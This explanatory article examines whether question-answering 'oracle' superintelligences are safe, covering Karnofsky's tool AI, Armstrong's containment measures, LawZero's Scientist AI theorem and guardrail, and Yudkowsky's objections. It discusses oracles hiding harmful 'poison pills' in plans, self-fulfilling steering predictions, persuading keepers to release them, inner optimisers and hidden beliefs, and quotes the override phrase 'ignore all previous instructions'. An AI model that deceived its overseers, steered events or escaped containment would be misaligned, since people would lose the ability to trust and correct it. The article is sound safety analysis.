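# Question-Answering Superintelligence: Is It Dangerous, and Would Misuse and Competition Make It So?

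## What a question-answering superintelligence is and how it could do harm

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An oracle is a superintelligence that only answers questions. It doesn't run laboratories, send messages or move money; people read its answers and decide what to do. The usual definition comes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*: "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous.

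The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. Michael Wilson, a subscriber to the SL4 mailing list, used it in December 2005 when he wrote that Bostrom preferred to build an oracle. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that he had no settled opinion, but that the goal of answering questions looked easier to specify than that of remaking the world well. His rough specification was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages.

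Most of the arguments in the later debate already appeared in that exchange. Wilson called an oracle "tremendously dangerous". He argued that anyone who asks it for a plan lets it reshape the world through them, and that if anyone could use it, some fool would soon ask how to build a self-improving AI. He also thought that careful researchers who built one in secret would lower the overall risk. Bostrom agreed that the people who could ask questions would be very powerful and that access would need to be limited.

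### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two other designs, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range. Even an AI that did an office job without supervision would count as a sovereign. One reader of the guide compared oracles to pocket calculators, genies to industrial robots and sovereigns to automated trading systems.

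These designs differ more in how their makers can control them than in what they can bring about. A genie that receives only questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can do what a genie does if a person carries out its step-by-step instructions.

The definition of an oracle covers only the system's output, not its internal workings. Bostrom allowed for an oracle with no aims, and for one that is an agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal) whose only permitted action is to answer. A companion paper to the 2012 article, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, deals with the confined agent. It gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name, and its suggested precautions include a Faraday cage, high explosives that a gatekeeper could set off, and a concrete bunker around it all.

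Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this picture in 2012. A LessWrong user reposted the objection as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky contrasted two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the phrase "tool AI" back at least to Karnofsky's 2011 discussion with the donor Jaan Tallinn.

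Karnofsky's tool has no driving aim. He contrasted it with the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile agents confined to a box or agents carefully designed with the goal of being helpful. But judged only by its outputs, an oracle is a kind of tool, because it presents results and leaves people to choose and act.

### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

People who call an oracle "non-agentic" may mean that it has no means of acting, that it has no goals, or that its training ignores the outcomes of its answers. An oracle can have one of these properties without the others, and an argument that relies on one can easily seem plausible because readers are thinking of another.

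In *The Scientist AI*, a design from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as having three ingredients, affordances, goals and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are the means of acting. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. They define having goals as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning. A classifier that simply fits its data has no preference, but it gains one if its makers give one class double weight.

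The technical name for training that ignores outcomes is consequence invariance: training never rewards a system for what its answers bring about in the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines it with transformations σ that shuffle consequences and leave everything else equal. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

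where Q is the predictor and σQ is the predictor after the shuffle. So no predictor can earn a better score through its effects on the world. The finished predictor is itself consequence-invariant if Q = σQ. That is a separate and stronger-looking claim, about the product of training and not the scoring rule, and the paper's safety argument still needs an assumption to get from one to the other: that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were at the start. None of this stops a system from understanding consequences. As *AI Safety* (2026) puts it, the system can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not increase its training objective.

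Route planners show that a system can have one of these properties without the others. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It cannot drive the car, it has no preference about where anyone ends up, and its scoring rule is not shaped by feedback from the roads. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, a later instalment of the same reading group, imagined a planner that differs only in its feedback. It tracks its users' devices and learns which recommendations reduce overall congestion. This planner still only displays routes, but its training depends on what drivers do after seeing them, so it may learn solutions that nobody wanted. For example, if the designers forget to count unfinished trips as failures, routes with more accidents could score well.

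A language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals relative to that text, and in a chat window it has no means of acting either. It can acquire goals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. It can also acquire them without further training if it is placed inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that turns its outputs into further queries or into actions such as sending emails and running programs. The scaffold's instructions supply a goal, and the model behaves as though it held that goal because it is imitating people, who pursue goals.

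| System | Means of acting beyond its output | Goals | Training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route planner | No | No | No |
| Route planner that learns from drivers' movements | No | Possibly, such as less congestion | Yes |
| Text predictor in a chat window | No | No, relative to its training text | No |
| Chat model after human feedback | No | Possibly | Yes, on raters' reactions |
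| The text predictor inside a scaffold | Yes | Yes, from the scaffold | No |
| Agent in a box | No | Yes | Depends on the design |

By definition, an oracle lacks only the means to act. People disagree about whether it could also lack goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that any oracle needs goals just to decide how to think, while LawZero is trying to build a highly intelligent system without them.

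### Five routes to harm

An oracle is dangerous in itself if it would cause harm even when everyone who owns or questions it is careful and well-meaning and no rival is racing them. It is dangerous to possess if the harm requires someone to be malicious, ambitious or in a hurry. An oracle could be either, both or neither. The remedies differ, because better training does little to stop a malicious user and guarding the building does little to prevent subtly false answers.

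An oracle could do harm in five ways. Its own goals may distort its answers. Honest answers may change events. Users (anyone who asks it questions) may ask for help with something harmful. The owner (whoever controls the system and decides who may question it) may gain power over everyone else. And somebody may convert the oracle into an agent. A single question can lead to harm in all five ways. For example, a health ministry facing a new virus might ask an oracle how to stop the epidemic.

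If the oracle has goals of its own, it may give the ministry a plan that works against the virus but also contains a hidden harm. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", and of the slower danger that society will depend on the system so heavily that nobody dares turn it off. Even a goal that isn't hostile to people can be dangerous. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that a system that aims only at accuracy can do better if the world becomes simpler, and a population under permanent curfew is easier to forecast than one that moves around. Wilson's worry about plans also applies, because an oracle that ranks plans by how fast infections fall may give the top rank to one with a side effect that the ministry would never have accepted but did not think to rule out. These dangers come from the system itself and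 don't require malice from the ministry.

An oracle with no goals can still cause harm when people act on its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts that hospitals in the capital will run out of beds in three weeks, and the ministry publishes the forecast. Residents leave, some of them carry the virus to towns that had none, and the capital's beds stay empty. This is a self-affecting prediction, or a "performative" one in the technical literature, meaning that publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that a system that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes its influence into account may have an incentive to pick whichever answer will make itself come true. Nobody lied to the ministry or meant harm, so this danger too comes from the system itself, although its size depends a good deal on who hears the answer.

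The ministry may not be the only user. Others may want to make a virus harder to stop, and the knowledge this requires overlaps with knowledge of how to stop one. Deliberately using correct answers to harm others is misuse. How much it matters depends on uplift, which is how much more the user achieves with the oracle than with other available resources. An attacker may also be able to act faster than defenders can respond. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even with help from friendly superintelligences, societies would need months or years to develop and deploy a vaccine, because the delay may come from clinical trials and manufacturing rather than from finding a candidate.

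Developers already limit who can use some models to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. LawZero's researchers accept that their system "could still be misused" and propose that a second copy of it estimate the harm an answer would do before anyone sees it.

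The ministry, or the company that runs the oracle for it, could also do harm, because it learns the answer first. It can decide which countries get the vaccine and what they must give in return. It can also ask which governments the epidemic will bring down and whose factories will stop. One such answer gives it bargaining power, and thousands might add up to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Rivals who expect this have a reason to rush their own systems into service without taking the time for safeguards. These dangers come from controlling the oracle, and they grow as its answers become more reliable, because its owner then gains more.

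Finally, stopping an epidemic takes thousands of decisions a day. Officials who at first read every recommendation may eventually let software place the orders, book the laboratories and message the hospitals. The oracle has then become an agent, even though the model inside has not changed. In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader caricatured the halfway stage as a program that works out its leading action and then displays "press Enter for achieving peace". People can also turn an oracle into an agent without building software around it, by asking it to write an agent and then running the code, as Wilson expected his fool to do. In both cases the danger at first comes from what people choose to do with the oracle they possess, but the resulting system may be dangerous in itself in ways that the oracle was not.

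Precautions against one kind of harm can make another more likely. If the ministry lets only a dozen vetted officials ask questions, it makes misuse harder but gives them more power. If it publishes every answer, it spreads that power more widely, but the answers then affect more of the events they predict and reach more people who might abuse them.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the leading AI systems of the time as dialogue systems that could plan well over only fairly few steps. They matched or beat good human programmers on software tasks of a few hours, but humans did better on longer ones.

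By November 2026 the leading models worked mostly as agents. Anthropic reported that its newest model had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The Chinese technology journalist 余 (2026) described a demonstration in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. A pure oracle is therefore no longer the default, and developers would have to choose to build one. They could withhold from a capable model the tools that competing models have, or train a different kind of system from the start, as LawZero is attempting.

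## The view that it is the safer kind to build

People who favour building oracles usually claim only that an oracle would be safer than an agent of equal ability, not that it would be harmless. Their reason is that a confined system can do harm only through its answers. Stuart Armstrong concluded in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer than general AIs".

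Karnofsky argued that a machine can work out the best action without taking it. Armstrong argued that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. Since 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have been trying to show that a particular kind of training would produce a question-answerer with no goals.

### Calculating an action without taking it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky assessed the institute, a research group that wanted to design a superintelligent agent whose goals were in harmony with what people want. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if the group had a formal argument for the agent's safety and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that switching on such an agent would mean betting everything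 on an untested theory.

Karnofsky thought a tool would avoid the bet. If programmers can separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that carries it out, they can have the software display the action instead. He believed this was possible for nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself consists of scoring possible actions before taking any, in which case a superintelligence could run as a tool too.

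Neither half of the tool's program instructs it to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to deceive the person reading the list. *Tools versus agents*, a short restatement of the idea, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool shows both plans to a person, who can reject the first. This check works well when a plan's fault is so obvious, but less well when the plan has thousands of steps.

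Karnofsky answered three objections. Some thought superintelligence would come from an AI rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and yields another tool. Others worried that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. His tool takes its data as fixed, and if it needs more, it displays what it would collect and why. People could then relax their review of these requests one domain at a time, as experience showed this was safe. Others expected teams racing for power to build agents anyway. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of how to make agents safe, since applying them takes time, and that the remedy was security to stop such people.

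Yudkowsky answered the main argument by saying that a system needs goals just to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, because existing software already searches hard for good answers without acting on them. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raised a more specific difficulty. To score an action, a tool must predict what would follow from it, which could mean at least two things. The tool could predict what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program displayed it. In the second case, a plan can score well because of how reading it affects people. The commenter thought that such problems would remain after moving from agents to tools.

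The separability argument fits software that people write line by line better than it fits today's AI. A neural network comes out of training as a mass of numbers. Its developers can refuse to connect it to the internet, but they cannot find the part that scores the options and confirm that the system is displaying what it calculated. Karnofsky allowed for exceptions of this kind, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, and added that such systems would be just as hard to equip with carefully designed goals. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to his exception than to Google Maps. Developers can easily cut off these systems' means of acting, but they have to rely on training for the rest of what he wanted, a display with no hidden purpose behind it.

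### A goal that enemies could agree on

Armstrong argues that designers have to specify less for an oracle than for an agent. An agent that will reshape the world needs an account of which outcomes are good, and people have never agreed on one. *Why safe oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Hitler and Gandhi, who would want opposite things from a superintelligent agent but could each say that an oracle should "stay inside the box and answer questions accurately". If two people with such opposed values can accept the same specification, it probably contains little that depends on values, and its designers have fewer chances to get values wrong. Bostrom also guessed in 2005 that answering questions would be the easier goal to specify.

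One commenter replied that Hitler and Gandhi could also both have said "Obey my commands", which is about as specific. The comparison isn't quite fair, because "my" refers to a different person each time, so they would be asking for two different machines. With the oracle they would be asking for the same one. But the commenter was right that a short sentence can be hard to turn into a program, even when people agree on the words. For example, it is unclear whether an oracle has stayed inside the box if its answer persuades its keeper to connect it to the internet, or whether an answer is accurate if every detail is true but it leaves out the fact that matters most.

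Other commenters asked whose questions would be safe to answer, and how soon an answer would give someone dangerous knowledge. Agreement on what the machine should be doesn't settle this, since one of the two people satisfied with it in the example is Hitler. A more hopeful commenter thought society could adapt to a safe oracle, partly because people could ask it in advance what would happen if they learned certain things. Armstrong's argument makes it more plausible that someone could build an accurate oracle, but gives no reason to think people would use one well.

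### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is trying to turn the idea into a training method. Bengio and colleagues first proposed the system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper makes its case without equations and describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They intended the system to help human scientists, check AI agents' actions before the agents take them, and help researchers build still more capable systems safely. In July 2026 Bengio and 15 co-authors published the mathematical argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

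Bengio's team attributes the unwanted goals of current models to imitation of people and to human feedback, and calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. LawZero wants to carry out the training itself in containment, so that the system is unlikely to develop goals.

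### Separating what is true from what people have said

LawZero's researchers would start by sorting the training data into two forms, a process they call contextualisation. Direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 can be a fact. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is.

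Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit by imagining that someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on this text would come to repeat it, and more copies would make the problem worse. Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who post it.

The system must still work out which claims are true, although most of its data record only that someone made them. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", training has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. "X is true" is a latent variable, something nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. If chemists in many countries report that a compound has a certain property, the simplest explanation is usually that it does. That one fact can explain all the reports, whereas an explanation based on the chemists' habits of speech would need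 a separate account of each chemist. Bengio's team therefore expects training to favor facts as explanations, but lists this as an assumption that needs testing.

Users would then put their questions in the form reserved for facts, so the answer would address whether X is true, not guess what a person would say about X. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares the resulting system to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

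### The predictor

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

Training pushes these probabilities towards a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from certain initial beliefs and taking account of all the evidence. The initial beliefs, or prior, $P_0$, cover every possible causal model of the world that a computer program could express, and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The evidence is the contextualised dataset $D_n$. The target is therefore

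$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

The training objective J measures how far the Predictor Q is from the target $P_n$. It is zero when the two are equal on every question and positive otherwise, so there is exactly one best solution. This is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, whereas current systems have shown signs of becoming more deceptive as developers use more computing power to train them.

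Bengio's team defines an honest system as one whose answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of model it can consider and the data, and never on what the answers would achieve. An honest system can still be wrong, because the ideal posterior will be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad, and the Predictor only approximates that posterior. The Predictor also has no drive to find out more. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them, while Scientist AI would just average over both.

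For difficult questions, an "Explainer" helps the Predictor by generating relevant statements, much as a mathematician might sketch the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several such sketches. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer can be biased or even self-serving without much danger, because the Predictor checks everything it proposes. The statements are also in ordinary language, so people can inspect the reasoning.

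### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor might still try to steer events. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result. The easiest way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Consequence invariance should remove the reward for doing this. Under it, developers could not train the Predictor by reinforcement learning on what its answers bring about. They could not even save several versions during training, release them all and keep the one with the best record. They may add observed effects of its answers to the data for a future training run, where those observations count as evidence like any other.

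The formal definition rests on the shuffles σ from the previous section, and much depends on which shuffles it allows. Each σ rearranges the set of possible worlds under two conditions. It must leave the past as it was, and it must preserve the prior, so that

$$P_0(\sigma E) = P_0(E)$$

for every event E. In other words, σ swaps futures that the prior cannot tell apart. Reversing the outcomes of all future coin tosses is one example. The shuffled predictor σQ gives to each question the answer that Q gives to the shuffled question. The objective must score Q and σQ equally, and the training process has to meet a similar condition, that a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as the step from Q to Q′.

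An objective that rewards outcomes fails the test. Suppose that two predictors are equally accurate and that events A and B have the same prior probability. Releasing the first predictor makes A more likely, and releasing the second makes B more likely. An objective that rewards A scores the first predictor higher. If σ swaps A and B, the objective should score the second predictor higher, because releasing that one now makes A more likely. But a consequence-invariant objective would leave both scores unchanged, with the first predictor still ahead. The objective is therefore not consequence-invariant.

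*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also works through a case in which a predictor could steer if it wanted to. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at each turn. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor announces for a step to the right becomes the true probability, so every such forecast is accurate. Let b(z) be the announced probability of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. Left and right are mirror images here, and a consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

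$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

A predictor steering the marker to position 5 would have to push right from both 3 and −3. The equation rules this out, because a push to the right from 3 requires an equal push to the left from −3. But a predictor that always pushes the marker back to zero satisfies the equation. The symmetry does not protect against a symmetrical goal, or in cases where the past already settles the outcome.

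Real events have fewer neat symmetries than a number line, and Bengio's team did not analyse how many exist for the events people care about. The condition is also hard to verify by observing a system's answers, and the team hopes engineers can guarantee it through the design of training. The exact relation between the formal symmetry and the everyday rule against rewarding consequences is still an open theoretical question.

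### The guardrail that withholds answers

A predictor with no interest in consequences will answer a poisoner as readily as a doctor. LawZero therefore puts a scaffold around it, which asks the Predictor a second question before it releases an answer: would releasing this answer make some specified harm more likely? The designers choose the harm, H. The scaffold compares the probability of H if it releases the answer q with the probability if it releases nothing:

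$$\Delta = \big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})\big]_+$$

Here logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the user gets the message "noprediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then queries the Predictor about the effect of telling the user this, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of serious harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.75, which means answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42, and the scaffold would withhold the answer.

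The guardrail takes consequences into account, but its criterion is written in code that people can read and audit. It works best when giving no answer is the cautious choice. An emergency doctor who gets "noprediction" may be worse off than one who gets a risky answer, and Bengio's team accepts that such cases need a separate analysis.

Using the Predictor to guard against its own answers has an obvious weakness. If its errors lead it to underestimate harm, the guardrail will let harmful answers through. The theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

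### The theorem

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of H by more than a chosen amount $A_{\text{safe}}$ compared with releasing no answers. The increase is calculated from the ideal posterior $P_n$. The calculation covers the whole period of use, because many answers that each seem acceptable could together cause a catastrophe.

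The argument then sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, meaning their distance from the ideal posterior as J measures it. The predictors in one band are about equally inaccurate overall, though they may be wrong about quite different things. Two numbers matter:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random settings, before training.
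- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

If $\nu_t$ is the distribution of predictors that training could have produced by step t, the theorem is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof is short. The chance of a dangerous predictor is the average, over bands, of the chance within each band. Within any band, the dangerous share starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the overall chance is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

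The argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because training never receives a signal about which predictors cause H and so can favour them only by accident. The reason to expect a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio's team gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail, where the harm occurs only if the guardrail misses 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

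That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on that assumption, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If a single misconception about, say, emotional dependence made the Predictor miss all 10,000 messages, the probability of missing them all would be the probability of that misconception, which might be 1 in 100.

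An appendix gives a more careful version. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. Only a few of these dimensions matter for a given harm. If the errors point in a random direction, the share that falls on the harmful dimensions averages $m/d$, where m is the number of harmful dimensions and d is the total. With 10,000 harmful dimensions out of a billion, this is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a much larger share shrinks exponentially as d grows. Nobody yet knows whether the harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary a great deal with little change to its loss. If they do, the protection can collapse, according to the same appendix.

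### What the argument assumes, and what exists so far

Besides the two small numbers, the safety case requires a neutral prior and neutral data. It would fail if someone chose the data to make the ideal posterior cause harm. The ideal posterior must also be safe when it acts as its own guardrail, and checking each answer separately does not establish this. Finally, the data must contain enough information to recognise the danger, because an unprecedented hazard that the ideal posterior misses would not count as dangerous under the definition.

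Neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be calculated directly for a real system. Bengio's team suggests testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by collecting many predictors with about the same loss and searching hard for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them. The loss bands that matter most are also the hardest to sample. A randomly initialised network will practically never be as accurate as a superintelligence, so nobody can draw enough networks that accurate at random to measure what share of them are dangerous. The team mentions methods from statistical physics that might help to estimate that share.

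A weaker result does not assume that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if the ideal posterior is safe with its guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. The result does not cover systems at any finite stage of training, which include every system that people will use.

As of 2026 Scientist AI was mostly a design. The July paper lists what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It argues that the system could in principle predict as well as a language model trained on the same data, but doesn't show that current methods achieve this. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, and that accurately evaluating some of the hypothetical questions required for training was an open problem. In the full design,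 training starts from random settings, so LawZero can't simply convert an existing language model. The July paper does suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualised data as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that a good enough predictor will become an agent whatever its makers intend. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post from before the 2026 paper, argues that the model that best fits the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The post's reason is that consequentialist reasoning is general, and generality helps with prediction. A commenter replied that the post's examples start with an advanced agent in a box, whereas people make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

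Bengio's team considers a version of this worry, that training might by chance produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goals. They reply that the source of harmful answers doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser, like any other source of error, would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way, and predictors that do this are rare in every band. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out, and that training wouldn't reward it for manipulating future data, because the dataset is fixed.

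This reply depends on the claim about rarity. If competent reasoning about the world tends to come with something like an inner optimiser, such systems might be common among predictors accurate enough to be useful, and counting all the ways errors could fall at random would give the wrong estimate of their rarity. The fixed dataset does remove the most obvious reason for a predictor to steer events. Whether another reason could arise inside a very capable network depends on how networks learn, and the theorem assumes an answer to that question.

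A related objection is that a system could internally represent an answer as dangerous and report otherwise. Getting a model to report what it internally represents as true is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. LawZero's partial solution is to make the Predictor reason through explicit statements that must be consistent with one another and help explain the data, so that a plausible but false rationale would tend to reduce its accuracy. Bengio's team concedes that the problem "is not fully resolved", since a network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. They argue that the theorem doesn't need a full solution, because a predictor that acts on hidden beliefs to cause harm still has to make the same coordinated errors. This reply therefore also depends on the claim that such errors are rare.

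Another worry is that even under the ideal posterior, the best explanation of some data may be that a malicious agent produced them, and a system that adopts this explanation might seem to adopt the agent's aims. Bengio's team distinguishes believing in such an agent from being one. A predictor that gave weight to this explanation would also predict that the agent would do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This seems right for the ideal posterior. A real predictor might model the agent well and still underestimate the harm, but the theorem covers this kind of error too.

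Other objections concern the Predictor's accuracy. Much of what people write is about contested or moral questions, which may have no true answer. Storing "A said that torture is wrong" avoids taking a side, and the accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Almost no records in politics or everyday life would be marked as facts, so the Predictor might not learn what a factual question means in those areas. The reply is that training always makes it estimate whether a recorded claim is true, so every claim gives it practice. Exact Bayesian reasoning is also far too slow for any computer, so the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio's team would allow for the error with wider safety margins and more frequent refusals to answer.

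Finally, a system that only predicts may lose out to agents that can run experiments and look things up. Bengio's team answers that the scaffold can do both, with the Predictor checking each step. Any goals would then be in code that people can inspect. But the complete system might well be an agent, and the theorem covers only the Predictor.

### What the argument leaves out

The announcement of the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the argument addresses only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is already researching. The paper also does not address what happens when several predictors interact.

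The guardrail offers some defence against misuse, as the toxin example shows. The Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for bypassing a chatbot's rules, only as a record that somebody wrote those words. Fornasiere and colleagues would still restrict and regulate access. They think a safe public version may be possible with only two further rules: users must ask in the factual form and may not ask how an agent would behave. The second rule would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug. No theorem shows that these protections work, and the people who run the system can presumably change the rules.

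The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, make a policy case for tool AI. They want governments to encourage powerful AI that people can control and to hold back systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy. Their case depends on governments being able to tell a tool from an agent and enforce that distinction, but it doesn't require proof that a predictor will never develop goals.

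## The view that its answers are dangerous whoever owns it

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that limiting a superintelligence to answering questions removes much less of the danger than Karnofsky hoped. He helped found the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised, and answered the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). In September 2021 he argued about similar ideas in a long online discussion with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.

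The argument is that to answer a question about how to achieve something difficult, such as curing a disease, a system has to search through a huge number of possible plans. A strong enough search will find plans whose effects people can't judge, and people will carry them out anyway because they want the cure. A plan with a terrible side effect will have that effect whether a robot or a conscientious health ministry carries it out. Yudkowsky and Soares also make the separate claim that training a system to solve hard problems tends to give it goals of its own.

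Yudkowsky made these points at different times to different opponents. In 2021 he asked readers not to call any one of his replies his main argument, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doubts.

### Searching for a plan

In Karnofsky's sketch of a tool, the program scores every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps can't do this. He would build a route planner on A*, a standard method that tries promising routes first, using an estimate of the distance still to go. If that was too slow, he would use a weighted version, which guarantees only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest. Two such planners could calculate the same length for each route and still recommend different ones.

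For open-ended problems there isn't even that guarantee. The answer depends partly on what the user asked for and partly on which plans are easy for the system to invent, and nobody chose which plans those are. The system may also have to invent a great deal. In Yudkowsky's example, the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They needed original computer science, and he expects a planner that outdoes humanity would need to do its own research.

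In 2021 Yudkowsky tried to describe the danger of a search without assuming a scheming mind. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will actually lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but if killing the people who could switch it off leads to more paperclips, its outputs will tend to kill them. A superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, since it couldn't pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery, but Yudkowsky expects it to find any strategy that a person can see. He had already warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a superintelligence would look for ways to reach its goals that its designers did not have in mind.

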